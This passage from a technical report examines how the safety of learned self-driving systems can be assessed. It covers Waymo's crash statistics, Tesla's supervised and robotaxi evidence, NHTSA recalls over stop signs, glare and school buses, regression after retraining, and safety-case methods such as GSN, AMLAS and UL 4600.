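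An assessor who began 95 percent confident wouldn't need any driving. The result therefore depends heavily on the source of that initial confidence, and a learned driver offers few good sources. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) says that machine learning rules out most established ways of gaining assurance, which makes evidence from the road more important. A proved braking rule in a runtime guard could support strong confidence that the car can stop in time for a sign it has detected, but no comparable proof shows that it will detect a half-hidden sign.

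Earlier miles can also serve as prior evidence when a car moves to a new city. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) examines this case. Counting those miles in full may make the assessor overconfident, but ignoring them wastes information. The same problem arises with every new version of the software.

### Waymo's driverless record

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. That is almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's minimum, but at the 2013 national rate human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over that distance. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately, so it compares more frequent events.

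The main peer-reviewed comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers is a 2025 paper by Kusano and colleagues in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, which covers 56.7 million miles. According to Waymo's summary, its cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections, 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 82 percent fewer that injured cyclists. Waymo applies the same method to the newer mileage reported on its website. The human baseline comes from police reports for passenger vehicles in the same areas. It excludes motorways and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most.

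The table's human column shows the number of crashes expected at the baseline rate over Waymo's mileage. Some counts were calculated from Waymo's published percentages. The 95 percent intervals were calculated for this report from Waymo's counts, with the human figure taken as exact.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Human baseline | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
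| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 15 | 404 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |

Chance alone can't explain differences this large, but the results for serious crashes in single cities are much less certain. Waymo lists a 100 percent reduction in serious crashes for both Austin and Atlanta because it had none in either city. For Austin, with 21.1 million miles, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.14 serious crashes per million miles, only slightly under the human rate of 0.17. For Atlanta, with 8.6 million miles, the upper limit is 0.35, which is above the human rate of 0.22. The Atlanta record on serious crashes is therefore inconclusive, although Waymo had 87 percent fewer injury crashes there than the human baseline.

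#### Whether the baseline is fair

The intervals don't account for errors in the human baseline, which is what most of the dispute is about. About 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo adjusts the police count upward. Without this adjustment, the human baseline for injury crashes would be about 696 instead of 1,024, and the reduction would be 74 percent instead of 82. Omitting it would understate Waymo's reduction, because Waymo has to report every crash involving an injury, but the comparison shows roughly how much the adjustment matters.

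Waymo's cars also drive many miles empty, which probably lowers their injury count a little. Empty miles can't account for most of the difference, because the reduction in airbag crashes, which depends less on how many people are on board, is also 82 percent.

Two other problems are harder to measure. Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo doesn't adjust for the time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages. And if Waymo can't obtain the police report for a crash that may have been serious, it marks the crash as unknown. The serious category has only three crashes, so three more would reduce the improvement from 95 percent to 90.

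Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human average includes old cars, so the comparison may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo that tested this objection with insurance claims. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90 percent fewer than drivers of the latest cars, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference. The study doesn't separate out drunk or distracted drivers of new cars.

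#### An independent count

Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, dealt with unreported crashes differently. They read the federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each crash if the car had carried no expensive sensors or company name. Only 22 percent of the 736 crashes met that test.

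Carrier Management (2026) reports that driverless Waymo cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 percent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, according to Smart Cities Dive. With 64 crashes, chance alone means the reduction could be anywhere from roughly 60 to 76 percent. The study is a preprint, and its judgements about what people would report are subjective, though at least two of the three researchers had to agree on each.

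Axios reports that the reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix but only 35 percent in San Francisco, and that in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human one. Waymo reports a 90 percent reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. The two studies count different crashes, but their different baselines probably contribute to the gap too. The IIHS used the whole urban area, including quieter suburbs, while Waymo weighted its baseline towards the busy streets where it drives. If that weighting made the San Francisco baseline twice as high as it should be, Waymo's reduction there would still be 80 percent.

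The IIHS also found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40 percent less often than they rear-ended human-driven ones. A car that often braked for no reason would probably be rear-ended more often, so this is mild evidence that Waymo's checks don't interfere too much.

#### What the record is evidence for

By the second standard, Waymo's cars are very probably safer than human drivers on the city streets where they operate. The crash record is much weaker evidence about the third standard, because a car can run a stop sign at an empty junction without appearing in any crash report. Even a very good average could hide the stop-sign fault in the imaginary car above. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that combined safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual failures, according to Infobae.

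Waymo's crash figures measure the combined performance of its driving network, lidar, detailed maps and a separate onboard layer that checks the network's paths. They don't show how often the network would have crashed without the checking layer, or how a car with only cameras and a single network would perform.

### Tesla's supervised miles

Tesla's supervised fleet drives far more miles than Waymo's fleet, but a person is watching in each car. Suppose one system makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and its drivers catch 99.9 percent of them, while another makes one every 100,000 miles and its drivers catch 90 percent. Both crash once per million miles. Without a driver, the first would crash 1,000 times as often and the second ten times as often. An assessor couldn't distinguish the two systems by their supervised crash rates.

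The share of mistakes that drivers catch can also change as the software improves. A driver whose car has stopped correctly at 5,000 signs may not be watching closely at the next one. A better network could therefore have the same supervised crash rate as a worse one, or a higher rate.

Counting the driver's interventions is more informative, but the result depends on which interventions people count. *Elon Musk praises the 'exponential improvement' he's seeing in Tesla's full self-driving* (Hetzner, January 2025) reported volunteers' data on version 13.2, which showed 724 miles between critical interventions on highways and 40 in cities. Tesla had never released its own figures. Waymo had reported 17,311 miles between interventions for 2023, but its trained test drivers and the volunteers may have taken over for different reasons. The Tesla figures are also nearly two years old, so they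 are weak evidence about its current software. An intervention also doesn't prove that the car would have crashed, since a nervous driver may brake for a stop sign just before the car does.

Differences in where people use the software can distort crash-rate comparisons even if it is exactly as safe as human drivers on each kind of road. Suppose both crash once per million miles on highways and four times per million in cities. If 90 percent of the software's miles are on highways, it crashes 1.3 times per million miles overall. Human drivers who split their miles evenly between highways and cities crash 2.5 times, so the software looks 48 percent safer. Drivers can also switch the software off in heavy rain, so that those harder miles count as human driving.

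Federal filings don't resolve this because companies must report certain crashes in which automation was engaged within 30 seconds of impact, including crashes under supervision, but not the miles driven. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* says that Tesla accounts for most Level 2 reports and attributes this to the size of its fleet rather than a higher risk per mile. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes three more fatal crashes in which Tesla's filings listed either FSD or Autopilot, its older driver-assistance software, as engaged. Redactions in the federal records make it harder for outsiders to judge what part the software played.

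Researchers can learn something from crashes without knowing the mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for driverless cars with the mix for human drivers. In Waymo's figures, collisions between vehicles at intersections make up about 8 percent of injury crashes, against 39 percent in the human baseline. An unusually high share of crashes at stop signs would be a warning about any company's cars. But the method can't give a crash rate, because a company whose cars had ten times as many crashes of every type per mile would have the same mix.

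Tesla's driverless robotaxis could provide much better evidence, because no driver is there to correct the network's mistakes before they cause crashes. Teoh and colleagues could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, since its competitors published little or no driverless mileage, and the study's data end before Tesla's robotaxi service began. At the human serious-crash rate that Waymo uses for Austin, Tesla would need about 18 million driverless miles there without a serious crash to show that its cars do no worse than human drivers. Outsiders could check such a claim only if Tesla published its driverless miles for each city and an unredacted account of each crash.

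## Correcting a fault when there is no line to change

When a crash or a complaint reveals a fault, the developer has to remove it and show that it is gone. Both steps can be quick if the fault is in written code, as in Tesla's 2022 recall of its "rolling stop" feature.

### A rolling stop written in code

The feature let cars running FSD Beta, an early version of Full Self-Driving, pass some stop signs without halting. Tesla described it in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), a form that manufacturers file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American vehicle-safety regulator. A car would roll through only if all of these conditions held:

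- The driver had enabled the feature.
- The car was approaching a junction with a stop sign on every approach.
- It was travelling below 5.6 miles per hour.
- It detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
- It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
- It had sufficient visibility.
- Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less.

Otherwise, the car would stop fully. A car rolling at 5.6 miles per hour, or 2.5 metres per second, would score −2.4 on the stopping formula. Tesla knew of no crashes caused by the rolling-stop feature, and Musk said "there were no safety issues" (Insurance Journal, 2022). After two meetings with NHTSA, Tesla agreed to disable the feature in 53,822 vehicles through a software update. An assessor could confirm the repair by checking that the feature was off, without watching cars at thousands of junctions.

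The behaviour continued after Tesla disabled the rolling-stop function. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality* stated that later releases would not contain the function. In February 2023, Tesla recalled all 362,758 vehicles with FSD Beta, and Fortune (2023) lists failing to come to a complete stop among the reasons. Six months after this second recall, version 12, which had no such function to disable, rolled over the stop line on Musk's livestream.

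### What a developer can change instead

The developers of a learned driver can change its training data or its reward. They can also leave the network alone and add a stop-sign rule to the runtime guard, or keep the car away from places where it fails. Waymo did something like the last of these after one of its empty cars came to an impassable flooded road on 20 April 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) refers to "operational changes" that Waymo made the same day.

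An assessor can read a new rule in the guard or a new limit on the car's routes, but has to infer from tests whether a change to the data or the reward worked. Suppose a network rolls through one stop sign in 200, and the developer retrains it. By the rule of three, 600 full stops in a row would show with 95 percent confidence only that the new rate is below the old one. Showing a tenfold improvement would take 6,000 in a row.

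### What Tesla can answer about a learned fault

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether Tesla's FSD breaks traffic laws. Its letter to Tesla that December, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), cites 62 complaints, 14 crash reports that companies were required to file, and 4 media reports. The complaints and reports allege that cars ran red lights, entered oncoming lanes or went straight on from turn-only lanes. The investigation also covers how FSD responds to signs, and the letter lists Tesla's "Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control" feature as part of the system.

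For each crash, NHTSA asked Tesla for a timeline beginning 30 seconds before the first violation. It had to include what signals, signs and markings the system perceived, whether it perceived them correctly, whether the map conflicted with what it perceived, and what the car planned to do. NHTSA also asked Tesla to list every modification that might relate to the fault, with the reason for it and any reduction in violations, and to identify the "failure mechanism". Tesla's reply was due on 19 January 2026.

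Engineers could answer most of these questions about a modular stack from its logs and code. A learned system's planned response is easy to report because the network outputs a path. If the network has a separate output for traffic lights, Tesla can also report what it perceived, although the path may not have depended on that output.

Version 15 of FSD, which Tesla began releasing to a first group of drivers in November 2026, may make it harder to establish what the network detected. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces release notes that describe a new display replacing "all of the explicit model signals" with a single visualisation. If the network no longer has a separate output for a red light, investigators would have a generated picture instead of a record of what it detected. But the notes concern the display, so Tesla may still log those signals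 elsewhere.

NHTSA's request for modifications is hard to answer fully because retraining can change every weight, so any retrained release might affect how the car responds to red lights. Tesla can list the changes its engineers made deliberately and compare test results before and after. NHTSA also asked how the system handles conflicts between the map and the cameras. A programmer can write a rule for that in a modular stack, but with a learned network, Tesla may have to feed it conflicting inputs and report how it usually responds.

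NHTSA's question about the failure mechanism is the hardest to answer. Suppose Tesla suspects that a car ran a red light because the network responded to the green light for the next lane. Editing the green light out of the recording and rerunning the network could confirm this for that crash, but engineers still wouldn't have found a part to replace. NHTSA also asks how consistently FSD obeys each kind of traffic law, which Tesla could answer with a violation rate if it can find and count the violations.

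### An update relevant to three crashes out of nine

Finding the failures has been difficult in NHTSA's separate investigation of how FSD handles sun glare, fog and dust, which opened in October 2024 after a Tesla running FSD killed a pedestrian. FSD's degradation detection is supposed to recognise when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver. EcoloAuto's *L’enquête de la NHTSA sur le FSD de Tesla* (2026) reports that NHTSA upgraded the investigation in March 2026 to an engineering analysis, which covers 3,203,754 vehicles and can lead to a recall. NHTSA had linked nine crashes to the problem, one of them fatal, and planned to examine six more incidents.

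Tesla updated the warning function after the pedestrian's death. According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, Tesla told NHTSA that the update would have affected about a third of the nine crashes, and Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* gives the number as three. Even by Tesla's account, the update would have made no difference to the other six crashes, and it might not have prevented the three it would have affected. NHTSA found failures both before and after updates.

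A better warning also leaves much of the fault uncorrected. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. The warning function checks the driving system, but both depend on the cameras, so glare can make both fail at once.

Jalopnik also quotes NHTSA's concern that Tesla may have under-reported crashes because limits in its data and labelling kept it from identifying them consistently. Tesla can't measure how well an update worked if it can't find the failures before and after it. Neither investigation appears to have closed or led to a recall by December 2026. A Turkish news report from September, *ABD'li vekilden Tesla'nın Autopilot ve FSD sistemlerine ilişkin NHTSA'ya harekete geçme çağrısı*, mentions both but gives no outcome.

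### Waymo's school-bus recall

Written rules don't guarantee that a fault will be easy to fix. Waymo's onboard layer checks paths against traffic laws, yet in autumn 2025 its cars repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped with red lights flashing and small stop signs extended from their sides.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes the fault to an interaction between two functions. It had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including buses. The problem appeared only after a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions. The system could then classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and make the car drive on. Waymo doesn't say how much of either function is learned.

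Waymo's engineers found the cause in October. Between 5 and 17 November, the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that staying stopped for a school bus took priority over getting out of another vehicle's way. In a rulebook, this would mean ranking the first rule above the second. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions related to the fault.

The violations continued. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* (2025) reports that police for the Austin school district had a video from 1 December of a Waymo car passing a bus that had been stopped for nearly a minute with its lights flashing. Another violation, on 12 January 2026, had a different immediate cause. According to preliminary findings by the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student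 Passengers* (2026), the car stopped and sent a query to a remote human assistant to check whether it was facing a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

NHTSA opened a query in November 2026 into whether Waymo's fix was adequate. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's finding that "a majority of incidents" came after the fix. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports Waymo's statement that it had received no citations since March, but a car can pass a school bus without getting a citation.

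NHTSA's finding shows that violations continued after the fix, but the fix may still have reduced their rate. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix, and up to a year of driving came after, so most of the incidents could have come after the fix even if it had halved the rate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the total is not public, so outsiders can't calculate the two rates.

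Waymo's engineers identified a specific cause within weeks, which is harder to do in a single network. But a car can pass a school bus for several reasons, and correcting one leaves the others in place.

### How retraining can break something that worked

Waymo's August release caused a *regression*, meaning that an update broke something that had worked before. Retraining a network can cause one because the same weights affect many situations. Suppose a very simple network adds a score for how red an object is to a score for how octagonal it is, and brakes if the total exceeds 0.8. It wrongly brakes for red advertising boards, so training reduces the weight on redness from 1 to 0.6:

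| Object | Redness | Octagonal shape | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear stop sign | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.80 | 1.44 |
| Half-hidden stop sign | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Red advertising board | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.64 |

The car no longer brakes for the board, but it now drives past the half-hidden sign. Raising the weight on shape to 1.5 would correct all three results. Training on examples that included half-hidden signs would produce such a setting, but the developer may not have thought to include them.

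A new version of a driving model can fail less often overall and still fail in situations that the old version handled safely. Suppose the old version failed on 100 of 10,000 simulated approaches to stop signs and the new one fails on 60. The new version may have corrected 60 of the old failures and added 20 new ones. Testers therefore need to compare the two versions on each approach.

Correcting a fault may change any weight in the network, so developers have to retest every requirement that depends on it, including those unrelated to the fault. The test set should include every past failure. It also needs new scenarios, because developers may tune the network to pass the old ones. Rare conditions need many test runs. If the new version misses one half-hidden sign in 100, a test with 300 such signs has a 95 percent chance of revealing the problem, compared with 18 percent for a test with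 20.

Evidence about unchanged parts, such as the brakes or a proved braking rule in the guard, can remain valid. But Waymo's change to prediction caused trouble in an older function, so engineers also have to retest any part that uses the network's outputs.

### Whether miles from an earlier version still count

Road miles are the most expensive evidence to replace. Waymo's driverless miles come from many software releases. If every update reset the count to zero, a company that often updated its software could never accumulate enough miles.

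The school-bus fault shows the danger of never resetting the mileage count when the software changes. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) puts Waymo's total at over 100 million miles by July 2025. All of those miles came before the August release, so even a perfect record around school buses would not have revealed the fault that release introduced.

An assessor can give the earlier miles partial credit through the conservative Bayesian method that Zhao and colleagues used. Suppose a long record makes the assessor 95 percent confident that the old version runs no more than one stop sign in a million, and the assessor is also 95 percent confident that retraining has not made the network worse. Each belief has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, so the assessor can be at least 90 percent confident that the new version meets the same limit. As in the earlier example,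 that confidence reduces the failure-free encounters needed to show a rate below one in 100,000 from about 300,000 to about 83,000. If the assessor were only 55 percent confident that retraining had done no harm, the old record would not reduce the number needed.

The credit therefore depends mostly on confidence in the update. A developer's history of updates provides some, but less than one might expect. After 20 updates with no regression, the chance that the next one causes a regression could still be about 14 percent. It would take about 60 such updates to reduce that limit to 5 percent, even if all updates were alike. The developer also needs evidence about the particular update, and earlier miles could reasonably count towards the new version under these conditions:

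- The new version uses the same sensors and drives in the same ODD as the old one.
- The developer has run it on recordings of the earlier drives, including every known failure, and has tested it in closed loop wherever its planned path differs.
- It does no worse in any important kind of scenario, with enough runs of each kind to detect a decline.
- The guard is unchanged, or the developer has checked it again with the new network.
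- A small part of the fleet uses the new version first, and the developer can quickly restore the old one.

Releasing software to a few cars first mainly catches common faults. Waymo's August software didn't reach most of the fleet until mid-September, and the first known violation linked to the fault came on 22 September.

Tesla says version 15 of its software upgraded "every part of the end-to-end driving network" and improved the rate of critical interventions 25-fold. If the new network were better in every kind of situation, the miles driven by earlier versions would give a cautious estimate of its safety. But it could improve 25-fold on average and still respond worse to half-hidden stop signs, so Tesla would need to compare the versions scenario by scenario before counting those miles.

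## Building the safety case

Besides a scenario-by-scenario comparison of two software versions, a developer may have road miles, simulator results and a proof about braking. Each supports a different part of the conclusion that the car is safe. A safety case explains how they together support that conclusion, so that an assessor can check each step and accept or reject the argument as a whole.

### Claims, arguments and assumptions

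A *claim* is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the car runs fewer than one stop sign in 100,000". The *evidence* might be a log of 300,000 encounters without a failure. The *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim, in this case using the rule of three. An *assumption* is something the argument relies on without proving it, such as that the encounters were independent and typical of the ODD. If they weren't, the claim doesn't follow, even if the log is genuine and the arithmetic is correct.

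Engineers often draw safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Rectangles hold claims, called goals, with the overall claim at the top. A parallelogram below a goal holds the strategy for dividing it into smaller goals, and circles below the lowest goals hold the evidence. Rounded boxes at the side give context, such as the definition of the ODD, and ovals hold assumptions and justifications. A small diamond under a goal means its supporting argument or evidence is incomplete.

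A tidy GSN diagram can still contain a bad argument. In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) point out that GSN offers little guidance on whether the evidence is good enough, and that developers sometimes draw the diagram to document decisions they have already made. They prefer Assurance 2.0, a method by Bloomfield and Rushby that adds *defeaters* to the diagram. A defeater is a doubt or finding that would overturn a claim. The developer must refute each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

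### What UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 ask for

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case covering the whole autonomous product, including its maintenance and the people around it. It gives long lists of hazards and common mistakes, and the developer must address each one or explain why it doesn't apply. Someone independent of the development team must assess the safety case. The standard doesn't set a maximum crash rate or prescribe a design.

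Of the three documents discussed here, UL 4600 depends least on how engineers divide up the software. But it still treats perception, prediction and planning as separate topics, so the developer of an end-to-end network would have to argue that the network's perception is adequate even if it has no perception output to measure.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for systems that use AI. According to Chen and colleagues, developers who follow it identify hazards specific to the AI, define the boundaries and interfaces of each AI component, check the quality and coverage of the data, and monitor the AI in use. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) works through an example with an object detector. A detector has a clear boundary, with images going in and a list of objects coming out, so engineers can require it to report a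 stop sign at 60 metres. A developer can still apply the standard to an end-to-end network, but the component then covers the whole driving task, from sensor data to planned path.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a more detailed method from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages, each of which produces part of the safety case from a GSN template.

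In Stage 1, developers decide which of the car's safety requirements the learned component must meet. For example, an object detector may have to identify pedestrians on or near a crossing when the car is 50 metres away. If a conventional component backs up the detector, the detector's requirement can be less strict. In an end-to-end car, the network must meet the whole requirement to stop at a stop sign, and only a runtime guard can take over part of it.

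Stage 2 makes this requirement measurable. For example, the detector's box around each pedestrian might have to be at most 10 percent larger than the smallest box that fits. An engineer can check that on a single frame. There is no single correct path, however, because two drivers can start braking at different points and both stop legally. The requirement for an end-to-end network therefore has to cover the whole approach to the stop, as the temporal-logic formula does.

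In stage 3, engineers check that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Hawkins and colleagues imagine a system that recognises 43 kinds of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of obstruction. That gives 16,856 combinations, or 392 for each kind of sign, and the engineers must find any that have no data and justify the gaps. Accuracy is harder to define for imitation learning, where the label is whatever the driver did. A clip of a rolling stop accurately records the driver's behaviour, but that behaviour violates the requirement.

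In Stage 4, developers train candidate networks, compare them on test data kept out of training, and log their choices. The process is much the same for an end-to-end network. Hawkins and colleagues concede that when developers find a problem in testing, it is hard to see how to change a learned model to fix it.

Stage 5 of AMLAS requires verification that is independent of development, using formal proof, data the developers have never seen, or both. A hidden set of labelled images can fairly test a detector, but it tests a driving network only in open loop, where the network's outputs don't affect its later inputs. The assessor needs hidden scenarios in which the network drives, but AMLAS leaves most of this testing to its final stage.

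In Stage 6, engineers put the component into the car, test it there and check whether the rest of the system can tolerate its errors. For example, if a pedestrian detector is right in 80 percent of frames, the system can go by the majority of several frames. If the errors were independent, the majority of five frames would be right 94 percent of the time. But errors can be correlated, as when a branch hides a stop sign from a sign detector in all five frames. An end-to-end car may also have no later component to combine results from several frames. The car must also monitor whether the assumptions behind its safety case still hold. If engineers approved a detector only for daylight, for instance, the car should hand control to a human driver when the light fades.

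Hawkins and colleagues limit AMLAS to the learned component, and mainly to supervised learning from a fixed dataset. They take the requirements for the whole car as given. SACE, a companion method from the University of York, covers the complete system in its surroundings, and the Lloyd's Register Foundation describes it as sitting above AMLAS. A University of York white paper (2022) considered only specific machine learning tasks in a well-defined context and explicitly excluded end-to-end uses. A developer can borrow AMLAS's six stages, but would have to rework most of them to treat the whole learned driver as the component.

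### An argument about stop signs

Suppose a developer of driverless cars wants to support the claim "the car responds safely to stop signs in its ODD". The ODD is one city's streets with speed limits up to 30 miles per hour, day or night, in any weather except snow. The table divides the claim into five subclaims. No standard sets the pass criteria in the table, so the numbers are illustrative.

| Sub-claim | Evidence required | Pass criterion | Defeater |
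|---|---|---|---|
| The requirement is right | The stopping formula, with definitions of a governing sign, a safe gap and each exception; driving examiners' verdicts on recorded approaches | The formula and the examiners agree on 300 new approaches out of 300 | An instruction that drivers must obey but the requirement omits, such as the stop sign on a school bus |
| The training data cover the ODD | A count of recordings for each combination of light, weather and obstruction; a check of how the drivers stopped | At least 100 full stops for every combination found in the ODD, or a written reason why fewer are enough | A kind of sign in the city that is missing from the data, such as a portable sign at roadworks |
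| Tests bound the failure rate | Closed-loop approaches sampled as they occur in the ODD; matched runs that compare the simulator with the road | 300,000 independent approaches without a failure | The real car runs a sign at which the simulated car always stopped |
| Remaining failures are caught or tolerable | The guard's response on approaches where the network failed; an estimate of the harm from failures that get past it | The guard stops the car on 300 such approaches out of 300, and the estimated harm is below a limit set in advance | A single fault that hides the sign from both the network and the guard |
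| The claim survives updates | Results for the old and new versions on the same approaches, including every past failure | No past failure returns, and the new version does no worse on any kind of sign | A new kind of violation that appears after a release |

Multiplying the network's failure rate by the guard's gives a failure rate for the whole car. If the network runs fewer than one sign in 100,000, and the guard misses fewer than one in 100 of those failures, the car runs fewer than one sign in 10 million. The multiplication doesn't assume that the network and the guard fail independently, because the testers measure the guard only on approaches where the network has already failed. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 cars that each pass 50 signs a day would run at most about two signs a year. Each of the two limits holds with 95 percent confidence, so the assessor can be at least 90 percent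 confident that both hold.

The weak point is the source of the 300 network failures. Collecting them in ordinary driving would take at least 30 million encounters, so the developer would have to produce most of them by setting up difficult approaches to signs on a track or in simulation. If the guard handles these failures better than it would handle those in ordinary driving, the figure for the whole car is too optimistic. This could happen if the testers used only permanent signs that are on the guard's map.

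Evidence about the training data carries the least weight. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that good data can't guarantee that a model meets its requirements. Counting how often things appear in the data still helps testers decide what to test. If the data contain few portable signs, for example, the assessor should ask for many tests with them.

A defeater for one sub-claim can also undermine another. If the requirement omits hand-held signs, the testers have probably scored the car as correct when it drove past one, so some of the 300,000 successes may be failures. The developer could correct the requirement and repeat the affected tests, or narrow the top claim by keeping the cars away from roadworks. If the developer does neither, the assessor should reject the claim.

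### A safety case for a driver that takes instructions

RAISE is a method for building safety cases for vision-language-action systems, which can take instructions in ordinary language. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) applied it to SimLingo, the research network with a small language model. Their main concern is that a passenger might ask for something dangerous, such as reversing without checking what is behind the car.

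They began with hazard analysis and risk assessment, the procedure that car engineers use to identify hazards and rate them. They listed five functions for SimLingo:

- process the camera's information properly
- reach the destination
- comment on the driving situation
- "align the action space", meaning roughly that words and actions should match
- reject dangerous instructions

They then considered what could happen if each function malfunctioned in nine operating scenarios: at an intersection, changing lanes, making a U-turn, overtaking, speeding up, holding a constant speed, slowing down, stopping and reversing. The usual procedure covers only hazards, so they added "safe events", which describe what should happen when the car follows a harmless instruction.

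The analysis produced two GSN templates with blanks to fill in for a particular system, one for arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions and one for arguing that it accepts suitable ones. Both are necessary because a car that refused every instruction would be useless, and whether it should accept one depends on the situation. For example, "Keep going" is reasonable on an open road but dangerous at a stop sign.

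The top goal is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use in closed loop in the CARLA simulator, with a camera as its sensor and with vehicles and pedestrians that behave randomly. The argument would therefore establish nothing about a real road, even if every step were sound. Yu and colleagues don't report how often SimLingo refuses a dangerous instruction, and they don't set a rate it must achieve. Without those numbers, an assessor can follow the structure of the case but can't decide whether SimLingo passes.

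Stopping at a stop sign falls mainly under processing the camera's information. The two new templates don't address it, since nobody has given the car an instruction. SimLingo's poor results on Sahu and colleagues' scenarios are also evidence against the top goal, even within CARLA. Under the *RAISE* procedure, engineers find suitable evidence for each of the lowest goals in the system's documents, but they aren't told to look for contrary results like these.

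Yu and colleagues present the work as a first step and plan to extend it to ambiguous or hostile instructions and to more driving systems. So far, it is useful as a list of questions that an assessor should ask about any car that takes spoken or written instructions.

### What Waymo has published

Waymo has explained its method in more detail than most developers. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) makes absence of unreasonable risk the top goal and divides it into layers, each with its own acceptance criteria. The layers are architecture, behaviour and operations (Victor, 2021, Waymo slides). A broken camera is an architectural hazard, running a stop sign is a behavioural one, and the remote assistant's wrong answer about the school bus created an operational one.

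For behavioural hazards, Favarò and colleagues consider how severe a collision could be and what part the car played in the conflict. A Waymo car causes the conflict if it runs a stop sign, but has to respond to one if another driver runs the sign. Using separate criteria for each role prevents good performance in one from hiding poor performance in the other.

According to Victor, before Waymo releases new software across its fleet, staff from several departments compare the software's performance with targets Waymo set in advance. They make a recommendation to the company's Safety Board, which gives final approval. Monitoring continues after release. Waymo (2025) describes twelve criteria for the release decision.

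All of this describes how Waymo decides. An outsider could use it to judge whether Waymo asks sensible questions, but would need the full safety case to check the answers about stop signs. In October 2025, a member of a mailing list for safety engineers asked whether Waymo had a public safety case that outsiders had verified. Ladkin (2025), in *Waymo cars coming to London*, replied that he didn't know, and that he expected London to need its own safety case. Waymo's published evidence is mostly its crash record, which can't settle that question.

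### What Wayve has disclosed

Chen and colleagues, at the University of Warwick and Wayve, applied their framework to Wayve's end-to-end system, AV2.0. They divide the safety case according to how people develop the car, so the system doesn't need separable components. The case has three phases (requirements, testing and use on the road), with 15 stages in all. Each stage has five subcases, for people, tools, methods, materials and the working environment, and five more for measuring their quality. A full safety case would therefore have at least 150 subcases.

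This structure suits a single network, but much of the evidence it calls for is about the development process rather than the car. In one worked example, the evidence that a test manager is suitable is a résumé and a report that it meets set criteria. In another, the evidence for safe updates is documented procedures that have passed an audit. The paper works out three parts of the case in detail, and none of them includes driving results, which would belong in another part, the testing-phase materials. Competent staff and audited procedures make a good car more likely, but a car developed with both could still fail to stop at stop signs.

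The three examples also have no entries for defeaters, although the framework is partly meant to include them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their measures of evidence are mostly qualitative and not yet adequate for complex evidence.

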